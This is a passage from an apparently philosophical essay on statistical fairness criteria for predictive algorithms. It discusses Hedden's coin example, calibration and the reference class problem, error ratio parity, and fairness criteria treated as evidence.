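So fairness requires none of those ten criteria. The first premise states what "requires" means, and the third is arithmetic, so most of the dispute is about the second.

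Everyone in a population gets a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each coin has its chance printed on it. Each person then goes to room A or room B, again at random. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

Hedden asks whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their membership in a group. The algorithm in his example ignores which room each person is in and predicts from the bias of their coin. That bias is obviously the right thing to look at, and it isn't a proxy for the room, because the rooms had no influence on who got which coin. No other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Hedden sees no unfairness of any kind in the situation.

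Room A has 12 coins with a bias of 0.75 and 8 with a bias of 0.125. Room B has 10 coins with a bias of 0.6 and 10 with a bias of 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their biases suggest. In room A, 9 of the first 12 and 1 of the other 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. The base rate is therefore 10/20 in both rooms. With heads as the positive outcome, the other figures are:

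| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12/20 = 0.6 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 0.3 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 0.1 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 0.875 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 0.2 | 8/20 = 0.4 |
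| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 = 1.2 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

Each row shows a violation of one of the criteria. The algorithm's predictions fail independence, separation and sufficiency at once, and the failures are not due to unequal base rates, which cause the conflict in the impossibility theorems. Only calibration within groups holds, and it must, because each score is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

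The random assignment to rooms causes a small problem. Hedden states the criteria in terms of *expected* rates, so that a run of luck doesn't count as a violation, but the difference between these rooms is due to luck. If the 40 people go to the rooms at random, 20 to each, the chance of exactly this split is about one in 138 billion, and before the draw both rooms have the same expected rates. Someone could therefore say that the algorithm meets the criteria. This objection doesn't apply if the organisers instead deliberately send the people with these coins to room A. Everyone would get the same score as before, and it is hard to see how moving people between rooms could make those scores unfair.

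### Clear cases and close calls

The algorithm treats both rooms alike but makes twice as many mistakes in room B, because room A has clearer cases. In room A, a prediction of heads for someone with a score of 0.75 has a 0.25 chance of being wrong, and a prediction of tails for someone with a score of 0.125 has a 0.125 chance of being wrong. The average chance of a mistake in room A is therefore (12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.125)/20 = 0.2. In room B, every prediction has a 0.4 chance of being wrong.

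This problem is called *infra-marginality*. Hedden credits the idea to Ian Ayres, and its use in this debate to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). As Hedden reports Corbett-Davies and Goel's view, fairness concerns the marginal cases, the people right at the threshold, so the least promising woman an employer accepts should be exactly as promising as the least promising man. But error rates also depend on everybody further from the threshold, so they can differ between two groups even when the employer holds both to the same standard. Our lender's second group had a low false positive rate partly because 60 of its 100 members had a score of 0.

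Checking the marginal cases is harder outside the coin example. A lender whose records leave out informal loans may apply the same score threshold to everyone and still require applicants from one group to be more reliable than applicants from another. Hedden acknowledges that people will always disagree about which cases are marginal, because they disagree about which features a decision maker should consider.

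### Whether rooms can stand in for social groups

Race and sex differ from rooms because nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being in room B doesn't affect anyone's coin. Hedden accepts these differences but replies that a simplified case can remove distracting complications, and that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it.

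Hedden also describes a more realistic version, in which real people are randomly assigned to rooms and an algorithm's scores match each person's actual probability of a real outcome, such as reoffending. Past injustice may have given some of these people the features that raise their scores. The algorithm may violate the same ten criteria, but it still doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

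This reply works against anyone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates between *any* two groups. It doesn't refute someone who requires them only between groups with a history of injustice, because neither version compares such groups. But that person would still have to explain why the history requires equal error rates.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer such an explanation in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They argue that if a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, this can be grounds for moral criticism of the model, whatever the consequences of its predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged people and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. They worry that using such a model reinforces unjust social structures.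 The coin example isn't a counterexample to this view, because room B isn't a systematically disadvantaged group and nobody could make the predictions for it more accurate.

In *People are not coins*, Eleonora Viganò and colleagues (2022) point to a different disanalogy. The coin algorithm uses a fact about each person's own coin, whereas most predictive algorithms judge a person by the records of other people who seem similar. They think this difference matters morally, so that fairness might require a statistical criterion for predictions about people even if it doesn't for coins. Hedden's more realistic version concerns human behaviour, but it only partly answers them because it stipulates that each score matches the individual's own probability, which data about other people can't guarantee.

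### People who can't show that they are good risks

David Gray Grant defends separation in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). His argument starts with disadvantaged people, who often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A poor person who would repay a loan may live in a neighbourhood where many people default and have nothing in their file to distinguish them from those who default. Grant calls this problem *evidentiary unfairness*.

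Suppose that in the two-room example "heads" means "would repay", room A is a group of rich applicants, and room B is a group of poor ones. Half of each group would repay, but the lender has detailed files on the rich and little information on the poor. It approves 9 of the 10 creditworthy rich applicants and only 6 of the 10 creditworthy poor ones. The figures in the table stay the same, but now the creditworthy poor seem to have a complaint.

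Before the toss, there is nothing more to learn about a coin than its bias, but the lender could learn more about its poor applicants, for instance by asking for records of rent payments. It may have collected too little evidence about them, which no one could have done in room B.

Requiring separation wouldn't necessarily help the poor, though. With the same thin files, the lender could reach a true positive rate of 0.9 among the poor by approving everyone who scored 0.6 and three quarters of those who scored 0.4, chosen at random. The false positive rate would then be 0.85, compared with 0.3 among the rich. To make both rates equal without new evidence, the lender would have to judge the rich less accurately, for example by approving only 6 of the 10 who would repay and 4 of the 10 who wouldn't, which would help no poor applicant. If evidentiary unfairness is the problem, the lender seems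 to owe the poor a better chance to show that they would repay, and equal error rates are at most a sign that it has given them one.

Hedden could add that the unfairness lies in whatever left poor people with thin credit files, not in the algorithm that uses them. This is plausible if the lender has done all it reasonably can, but less so if the lender chose which records to collect, since that choice is part of designing the algorithm.

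### Judging a prediction apart from its use

One might object that the algorithm trivially treats no one unfairly, since nobody in either room wins or loses anything. Hedden replies that this objection concedes the second premise. If the criteria matter only when somebody acts on a prediction, it would be more natural to apply them to the action.

Hedden also suggests that a belief can be objectionable even if nobody acts on it. The example alludes to the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a private club in 1995 when a woman handed him her coat check and asked for her coat. If she assumed that a Black man at the club was probably staff, the belief itself seems objectionable, apart from the request.

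Finally, suppose people in the example whose coins land heads after a prediction of tails have to pay $10. The people in room A then pay $10 in total and those in room B pay $40. This is bad luck for room B, but the algorithm still hasn't treated anybody differently because of their room.

Defenders of equal error rates can reply that real benefits and harms aren't distributed by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a higher false positive rate for Black inmates seems unfair to them if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. But Hedden argues that because the harm depends on how people use the predictions, violating a criterion doesn't necessarily harm a group, so none of the criteria can be required on the ground that violating it does.

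Hedden thinks the remedy for an algorithm's harmful consequences often lies outside the algorithm. A rush-hour congestion charge, for example, reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city can keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, instead of designing a complicated charge to solve both problems. But Hedden accepts that such reforms may be politically impossible, and that there is then sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. A supporter of equal error rates might recommend the same change and disagree with Hedden only about whether the original algorithm was unfair.

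### What the coins leave standing

The example could not have refuted calibration, because an algorithm that gives each person's true chance is calibrated, in expectation, within any group that someone could pick out before the tosses. Hedden claims only that calibration is the one criterion on the list that the example doesn't rule out, not that this proves fairness requires it.

Several weaker conditions that aren't on the list survive as well. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, prove that calibration implies each of these:

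- *Predictive equity*, their name for sufficiency applied to scores, which doesn't require a score to equal the share of people who turn out positive.
- *Base rate tracking*, proposed by Benjamin Eva: the average score exceeds or falls short of the base rate by the same amount in every group.
- *Spanning*, their own proposal: each group's base rate lies somewhere between the lowest and highest scores in that group.

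None of the three implies either of the others. The coin algorithm is calibrated, so it satisfies all of them, and the example gives no reason to think that fairness requires calibration rather than one of these weaker conditions. Hedden allows in a footnote that fairness may require only predictive equity, and that the rest of calibration may be a matter of accuracy. But Nielsen and Stewart point out that an algorithm could satisfy predictive equity by giving every future reoffender a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 1. A judge who took those scores at face value would detain everyone except the future reoffenders.

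Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would have different value as evidence depending on the defendant's group. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of reoffending for one group and a 60% chance for another. To Hedden, that looks like treating people differently because of their group.

However, calibration can require the algorithm to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B has a bias of 0.3. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. Someone who thinks fairness requires both calibration and blindness to groups has to say that fairness is impossible here. Hedden would be inclined to drop the blindness requirement.

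### One person in several groups

A defendant is never only Black or only a woman. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this undermines the usual case for calibration, which Hu calls the "Same Meaning picture". An algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning a risk of 80%, to people in eight groups of equal size. This table shows how many in each group actually have the predicted outcome:

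| Score of 8 | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. It isn't calibrated by sex, because the averages are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

Emily is white, 20 years old and female, and has a score of 8. Her risk seems to be 80% if she is grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if she is grouped with women, and 70% if she is grouped with 20-year-old white women. Philosophers call this choice of group the *reference class problem*, and it has no agreed solution. According to Hu, anyone who says calibration by race ensures that Emily's score means the same as a Black defendant's has assumed, without argument, that race is the right way to group them both.

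Calibrating the score within more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated within the group of people it gets wrong. Hedden's coin algorithm avoids this difficulty only because nobody can pick out that group before the tosses. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads, which settles its reference class problem, but a court has no such information about a defendant.

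A defender of calibration could claim only that a score of 8 indicates the same average risk among women as among men. Hu thinks this would be little comfort to the people with the scores. The defender could also say that a miscalibrated score is unfair to someone *as a woman*. Hu replies that a judge who acts only on the score isn't treating the defendant as a woman any more than as a 20-year-old, and that no statistic can show which group membership explains the treatment.

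Hu is right that calibration within a few groups doesn't guarantee that a score means the same for every individual. But Hedden's claim is about what happens when calibration fails, and Hu's objection has less force there. A court that knows Hu's table and ignores it will overestimate the risk from women with a score of 8, as courts may have done with COMPAS. In a footnote, Hu grants that miscalibration within groups implies that some pair of people have scores with different meanings, but says this follows from miscalibration in the whole population. The table is a counterexample, since the overall average is exactly 80%.

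The objection does show that "fairness requires calibration within groups" is incomplete until someone says which groups. If it means all groups, fairness requires perfect foresight, which nobody can be obliged to have. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets that interest them. That is sensible advice to a forecaster, but a defendant may ask why the court was interested in race and not in sex. Nielsen and Stewart add that a list of important groups may leave some out. For example, it might omit people from rural areas, and a serious bias against them would still be worth reducing.

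### A hiring committee that treats everyone alike

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses an example of ordinary hiring to argue that fairness doesn't require calibration. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men and only 20 of the women have the experience to qualify. A committee reads the applications and judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of sex.

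| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass such a test, because changing the name wouldn't change its decision. But a rating of "qualified" is much better evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. If this made the committee unfair, men would have a complaint against it. Lippert-Rasmussen finds that hard to believe, and points out that men could still have the complaint even if the committee gave every man five extra points for being male, as long as the points didn't close the gap.

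It would also be odd if what fairness requires depended on whether a computer was involved. If a committee and an algorithm reached the same verdict on every applicant, the applicants could hardly call only one of them biased. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore rejects the view that fairness in sentencing requires calibration, at least where the miscalibration comes from different base rates.

He also uses an argument by Robert Long, who defends calibration, against calibration itself. Long argues that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants gives a Black defendant no reason to wish to be white, because COMPAS would have given a white defendant with the same answers the same score. Long concludes that if nobody has reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about the procedure. But the hiring committee would also have given a man the same verdict if he had applied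 as a woman, so Long's argument counts against calibration as much as against equal false positive rates.

The case as it stands has a gap, because the committee gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The positive predictive value differs between men and women (0.75 in one room and 0.6 in the other), but Hedden already denies that fairness requires it to be equal. Hedden could therefore agree that the committee is fair and still defend calibration for scores.

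But the verdicts are easy to turn into scores. Of the 260 people judged qualified, 180 are actually qualified, so suppose the committee gives all 260 a score of 0.69. These scores aren't calibrated by sex. To calibrate them using only its verdicts, the committee would have to change the score to 0.84 for men and 0.27 for women. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that this is the reverse of what Hedden says about miscalibration, because here the committee has to treat people differently by sex to achieve calibration.

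The change could do serious harm if the employer interviews only people with a better than even chance of being qualified. The calibrated scores would then shut out every woman, including the 20 who are qualified, 18 of whom passed the test. Hedden's preference for calibration over blindness looks much less attractive here than it did with unlabelled coins. A better response would be to gather more evidence. If the 66 women who passed took a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, about 21 would pass again, and 77% of those would be qualified.

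### Whether "mean the same thing" is a suggestive phrase

Saying that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for two groups has some of the faults that Lipton and Steinhardt found in names such as "fairness". In everyday use, if a word means the same thing when a doctor says it to two patients, each patient can rely on it. Calibration requires only that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. Readers can easily assume more, such as that one person's score is as reliable as anyone else's.

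"Meaning" is also ambiguous. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that in the sense philosophers of language use, "qualified" means the same for men and women in the hiring case, because the committee applies the same standards to both. In the sense common in fairness research, its meaning differs, because "qualified" is better evidence about men than about women. Hedden sees part of the problem and prefers the term "evidential value", which is an improvement but still leaves open which of Emily's groups determines that value.

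Hu traces the mistake to the difficulty of putting mathematics into ordinary language. Writers replace a clumsy string of conditional probabilities with a shorter phrase, which can leave out an important detail. The toy examples make this worse because people in them usually belong to just one group, so the question of which group to use doesn't come up.

Still, Hedden gives an argument for the phrase, and we can test that argument by removing the phrase. The claim is then that among people with a score of 8, the same share of Black and white defendants reoffend. This is a good reason for a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race not to adjust the score by race, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the court has treated Emily fairly.

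### Tracking base rates

Eva (2022) denies that fairness requires calibration and proposes base rate tracking instead. Base rate tracking requires any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups to correspond to a difference between the groups. If a lender gives Black applicants much higher average risk scores than white applicants, Black applicants should actually default much more often.

Eva's case against calibration, as Hu reports it, is an algorithm that predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores. The four groups of drivers are the same size:

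| Credit | Risk score | Young drivers' actual risk | Old drivers' actual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

The scores aren't calibrated by age. Among drivers with good credit, the old are safer than the young but get the same score. Among drivers with bad credit, the young are safer but again get the same score. The two differences cancel out. Young and old drivers both have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%, so the algorithm satisfies base rate tracking. Eva concludes that it is fair to both age groups overall.

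Hu doubts this. Credit scores have nothing to do with accidents among young drivers, so the algorithm assigns some of them twice the risk of others for no reason. It is little consolation to an old driver with good credit that old drivers with bad credit are treated leniently. An algorithm could shuffle its scores at random within each group and still satisfy base rate tracking, because each group's average wouldn't change. This suggests that Eva's criterion misses much of what people object to, though it doesn't refute the criterion, which could be necessary for fairness without being sufficient.

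Base rate tracking also requires an algorithm to reflect any differences between groups, and fairness may not require that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone puts their bags through the scanner even though some people pose more risk. Many people regard this as fair *because* it ignores the difference. Nielsen and Stewart report that base rate tracking also conflicts with equal error rates unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Spanning avoids that conflict, but only because it requires so little.

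### Matched pairs

In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) modifies equalized odds and predictive parity so that they no longer conflict. The modified criteria use *matching*, a method for estimating causal effects. An auditor pairs people from the two groups who are alike in everything except group membership, then compares error rates and predictive values only among those pairs.

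Suppose our lender's applicants with the same score have files that differ only in their group. The first group has 50 applicants with a score of 0.8 and 50 with a score of 0.2. The second has 20 with each of those scores and 60 with a score of 0. The auditor can match 20 pairs at 0.8 and 20 at 0.2, and leaves out everybody else. In each matched group, 20 of the 40 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 16 of them and 4 of the 20 who would not. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a positive predictive value of 0.8. The original gap in false positive rates, 0.2 against 0.05, came entirely from people without a match.

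The matched criteria can still detect some unfairness. If the lender lowered the scores of everyone in the second group, matched applicants would get different decisions, and the rates would no longer be equal. The matched criteria do not apply to Hedden's coins, because no coin in room A has the same bias as a coin in room B. If some did, the algorithm would treat the matched people identically. Matching therefore removes the effect that infra-marginality has on the usual criteria.

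It does so by leaving out the 60 applicants with a score of 0, and someone who thinks injustice caused those scores will object that the audit should be about these applicants. Matching also assumes that group membership can be separated from everything else. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that it often can't. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in a certain society, then a man and a woman who both studied mathematics aren't alike in everything but sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about income. If a lender rejects a Black applicant who earns less than a white applicant, an auditor who matches on income won't compare the two, but an auditor who thinks lower income is part of what it is to be Black may count them as alike.

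## How a statistical criterion can carry moral weight

Even if fairness doesn't require any statistical criterion, a gap between groups can still matter. It may be evidence of unfairness, or someone may find the gap itself objectionable on moral grounds when it has certain causes. After calculating the gap, we still have to weigh the evidence or defend the moral view.

### Mistakes as a sign of unequal concern

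A judge who knows that a defendant has an 80% risk of reoffending still has to decide what to do, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore thinks that equal predictive value mainly concerns what to believe, while error rates bear on how to act. Airport security searches people on slight suspicion because missing a terrorist is far worse than searching a harmless traveller. Criminal courts convict only on strong evidence, in line with the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people go than to punish one innocent person.

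Suppose a jury could convict white defendants only if their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but could convict Black defendants if they were more likely guilty than not. This is plainly unequal treatment. Hellman points out that we can say either that the jury needs less confidence to convict a Black defendant or that it tolerates more wrongful convictions of Black defendants for each guilty one it lets go. So the balance between the two kinds of error seems to show how much a decision maker cares about each group's innocent members.

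Hellman calls the corresponding criterion *error ratio parity*. It requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same in each group. In Broward County, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and about 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). COMPAS seemed to prioritize avoiding false negatives for Black defendants, as airport screening does, and avoiding false positives for white defendants, as criminal trials do.

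Hellman explains that this appearance is misleading because Blackstone's ratio is a rule for cases with a given amount of evidence, whereas error rates cover everyone, including people whose cases were never close. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court applying its usual standard of proof would release nearly all of them, and the ratio of errors would change even though the standard stayed the same.

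The same is true of our lender. It approves everyone with a score above 0.5, whatever their group, but the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1 in the first group and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 in the second. The second group's ratio is lower because its 60 applicants with a score of 0 bring down its false positive rate, but someone who relied on the ratio would conclude that the lender worries more about bad loans when the borrower is from that group. To make the ratios equal by changing only its decisions about the second group's applicants who scored 0.2, the lender would have to apply different standards to the two groups. It would approve 7.5 of those 20 applicants on average, while still rejecting all 50 people with that score in the first group.

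The measure is also ambiguous. Hellman defines it with rates, whereas Blackstone compared numbers of people. The lender makes 10 errors of each kind in the first group and 4 of each kind in the second, so its two ratios are equal by Blackstone's method, but only by coincidence. In a group with 40 applicants at 0.8 and 10 at 0.2, the same cutoff would produce 8 bad loans and only 2 wrongful rejections.

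So Hellman concludes that a difference in the ratios suggests unfairness but doesn't constitute it. It gives people a reason to find out why the base rates differ, and two answers would be worrying:

- The data may be wrong. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
- The data may be accurate because of an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them pay for a wrong that somebody else did to them. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*.

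Both are more likely for groups with a history of mistreatment than for two groups picked at random.

Hellman argues that the error ratios matter because they show how the difference in base rates affects people, which raises the stakes. This is a reply to the objection that the ratios add nothing here, since anyone who knows that the base rates differ can already ask why, and the difference in error ratios may follow from them by arithmetic. Better data cost money, and a large gap in wrongful detentions is a reason to spend it. Hellman's reply seems right, but it makes the gap more a reason to investigate than a clue about what the investigation will find.

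The comparison also has to be between the right people. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a risk tool should be judged by its effect on a minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime. Hellman responds with the example of an exam on which 22 of 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Unprepared men who never took the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The effect on the whole group is a good thing for a legislature to consider when deciding whether to adopt a tool, but a wrongly detained defendant is unlikely to accept it as an answer to their complaint.

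### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness without proving it, just as a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can be framed. Auditors often treat satisfying a criterion as necessary for fairness, and engineers who build it into a system treat it as sufficient, but counterexamples refute both views.

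How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the gap would be if the system were fair. Suppose an auditor believes that one lender in five is unfair, and that a gap in false positive rates appears at 90% of unfair lenders and 10% of fair ones. Finding a gap raises the probability of unfairness from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

Suppose the auditor learns that base rates in this market differ so much that 85% of fair lenders also have a gap. The same finding then raises the probability that the lender is unfair only to 21%. The numbers are invented, but they show why two competent auditors can draw very different conclusions from the same gap.

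Fleisher recommends working out which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting, then asking what results a fair system would produce. Suppose consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score for this purpose should be about equally informative for Black and white users, so poor calibration in one group would suggest unfairness. If the groups have different repayment rates, unequal false positive rates are to be expected and are little evidence of unfairness.

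New information can weaken evidence by removing its link to the conclusion, as the repayment rates do here, or by outweighing the evidence while leaving that link in place. For example, Lisa's coat on the rack is some evidence that she is in the office, but a colleague's word that she is away is stronger evidence that she isn't. Fleisher suggests that COMPAS may be a case of the second kind. Its calibration would count in favour of fairness, but the gap in false positive rates would count more heavily against it, because wrongful detention is a serious harm.

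This last step is doubtful as a claim about evidence. The seriousness of a harm makes it more important to find out whether it is unfair, but doesn't make it more likely to be unfair. Fleisher's better argument is that in a just society we wouldn't expect Black and white Americans to have such different rates of rearrest. That may well be true, but it is evidence against the society that produced the rates. Someone like Hedden could accept it and still think the algorithm treats no one unfairly. An auditor who reports "evidence of unfairness" should say whether they mean the score, the court's use of it, or the conditions the defendants grew up in.

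### What to find out before relying on a gap

A gap counts for little until someone has ruled out the ordinary explanations. At a minimum, an auditor would want to know the following:

- Does one group have many more clear cases than the other?
- Did somebody record the outcome equally well for both groups?
- Is the gap deliberate, and if so, why? Fleisher gives the example of a college whose scores are miscalibrated because it favours applicants from a group that it used to exclude. People disagree about such policies, but the miscalibration isn't a sign of hidden bias.
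- What does the decision do to people? In a case of Castro's that Fleisher discusses, "high risk" defendants get free anger management counselling. More harmless men than harmless women get it by mistake, and it is hard to see who could complain.
- Could chance explain the gap?

A calibration gap between groups is sometimes morally irrelevant. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and lead poisoning does children great harm. Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often, so the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups. The scores therefore aren't calibrated, but every house gets the repair.

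Even when a gap in a statistical measure indicates unfairness, closing the gap may remove the evidence without removing the unfairness. The makers of COMPAS could equalize false positive rates by levelling down, for example by raising white defendants' scores. Fleisher calls this *news management*, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, and compares it to a practice in one of Terry Pratchett's novels. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, so Pratchett's practitioners hit people on the head with a hammer to change that shape and improve their characters.

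*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) makes a similar point using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hellman prefers remedies that deal with the errors themselves. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones. An algorithm given defendants' race could count unstable housing only for white defendants, and would make fewer mistakes.

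### "What you see is what you get" and "we're all equal"

A statistical criterion can also matter as the conclusion of a moral argument. In 2016 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues tried to identify the assumptions behind such arguments. They distinguished the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability to sell, from the records that stand in for them, such as a CV. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reconstruct their position as a choice between two assumptions:

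- *What you see is what you get*: the records reflect the real qualities about equally well in every group, so a gap in the records is a real gap.
- *We're all equal*: the groups have the same qualities on the whole, so a gap in the records comes from faulty measurement.

On this reconstruction, a decision maker should use independence if and only if the groups are really equal and the records are biased. Friedler and colleagues supported the rule by defining "fairness" as similar decisions for people with similar qualities, and "non-discrimination" as decisions that don't widen the real gap between groups. Hertweck and colleagues observe that these are mathematical properties, and that the names are suggestive definitions in Lipton and Steinhardt's sense. A lender can use the rule to work out when equal approval rates would match the real distribution of creditworthiness, but not why matching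 that distribution would be fair.

"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the groups are equally able now, or that they were born with equal potential. Someone who believes in equal potential can accept that bad schools have left one group less able to repay loans. Hertweck and colleagues therefore describe a person's path from potential to ability, then to records, and then to a decision. *Measurement bias* is a distortion between ability and records. *Life's bias* is their name for whatever makes groups with equal potential end up with different abilities.

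They then justify correcting both by appealing to responsibility. People don't control the mistakes in a lender's records or the circumstances they are born into, so it seems unfair to deny them a loan because of either. This suggests a moral version of the rule, which is that independence should be used if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or from *unjust* life's bias. The rule says "unjust" because many people think some unequal circumstances are acceptable. For example, parents who read bedtime stories may give their children an advantage at school, which few people would call unjust.

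Hertweck and colleagues reject this plausible rule because of a medical case. Suppose that discrimination has forced one group to live near chemical plants, and pollution gives more of its babies a painful and often fatal disorder. Doctors can predict perfectly which babies will develop it. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines about once a month. Everyone has equal potential, and an injustice caused the gap, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. But nobody has any reason to want equal rates here, because the only way to achieve them is to withhold treatment from a baby who will develop the disorder or give migraines to one who won't.

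The case shows that the cause of a gap can't settle the matter alone, because it also matters whether the people selected benefit. Weerts and colleagues therefore add a step from the decision to its effect on each person. An interview benefits every qualified applicant who gets one, but a medical treatment benefits only the people who need it. A loan is more like the treatment, because it doesn't benefit everyone who receives it.

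### Fair equality of chances

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, use a principle from earlier philosophical work called *fair equality of chances*, which asks two moral questions before anybody chooses a formula. What benefit or harm is the system handing out? And what, if anything, justifies giving some people more of it than others? Call the benefit *U* and the justifying feature *J*. The principle is that people with the same *J* should have the same expected benefit whatever their group:

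E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = *a*) = E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = *b*), for every value *j*

Here E means the average, and *J* could be need, merit, effort or anything else that gives people a claim. Different answers to the two questions turn the equation into different criteria. If the benefit is approval itself, *U* is *Ŷ*. If nothing justifies unequal chances, *J* drops out, leaving P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*), which is independence. If people who would repay have a better claim than people who wouldn't, *J* is *Y*, and the result is separation.

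| The benefit | What justifies unequal benefits | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Nothing | Independence |
| Approval | An accepted factor, such as education | Equal selection rates among people alike in that factor |
| Approval | The actual outcome | Separation |
| Approval | The actual outcome, but only people with *Y* = 1 have a claim to equal chances | Equal true positive rates |
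| The outcome itself | The prediction | Sufficiency |

The last row makes more sense for advice than for predictions in general, which don't usually give anyone a claim to anything. If consumers take out loans when a credit tool rates the loans as affordable, they care about whether they will actually be able to repay. People who relied on the same advice could reasonably expect the same prospects.

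Baumann and Heitz also apply the principle to ProPublica's data. They assume that release is the benefit, that people who wouldn't reoffend deserve it, and that mistaken releases raise no issue of fairness. Under these assumptions, the principle requires equal false positive rates. With a single cutoff of 0.5, their simple model wrongly detained 35% of harmless Black defendants and 21% of harmless white defendants. Cutoffs of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants brought both rates to 30%, and accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%. But the court would wrongly detain more white defendants, and the principle can't rule this out.

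The principle's moral weight depends almost entirely on the choice of *J*, which is left to the user. An employer's goals are not enough to justify that choice. *Relative notions of fairness* mentions an employer that looks for people who will accept low pay. Such an employer could treat all applicants who are equally willing to accept low pay the same way, but few would call that equality of opportunity. Kasy similarly objects that most definitions of bias in the literature reflect the decision maker's interests, because they count any departure from profit maximization as bias. The assumption that people who would repay loans deserve them may be true, but it serves lenders' interests so well that there is reason to ask for an argument in its favor.

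The lender's records show that 50 people in the first group would repay and 20 in the second. What follows depends on the explanation.

### If the records are biased

The philosopher Reuben Binns, whom Hertweck and colleagues cite, imagines loan officers who are more forgiving when men pay late. Suppose our lender's staff overlook late payments by the first group and record them for the second. By the standard they apply to the first group, 50 people in the second would count as repaying as well. The moral premise might be:

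People who are equally likely to repay have an equal claim to a loan, and nobody should be denied one because the lender misjudged them.

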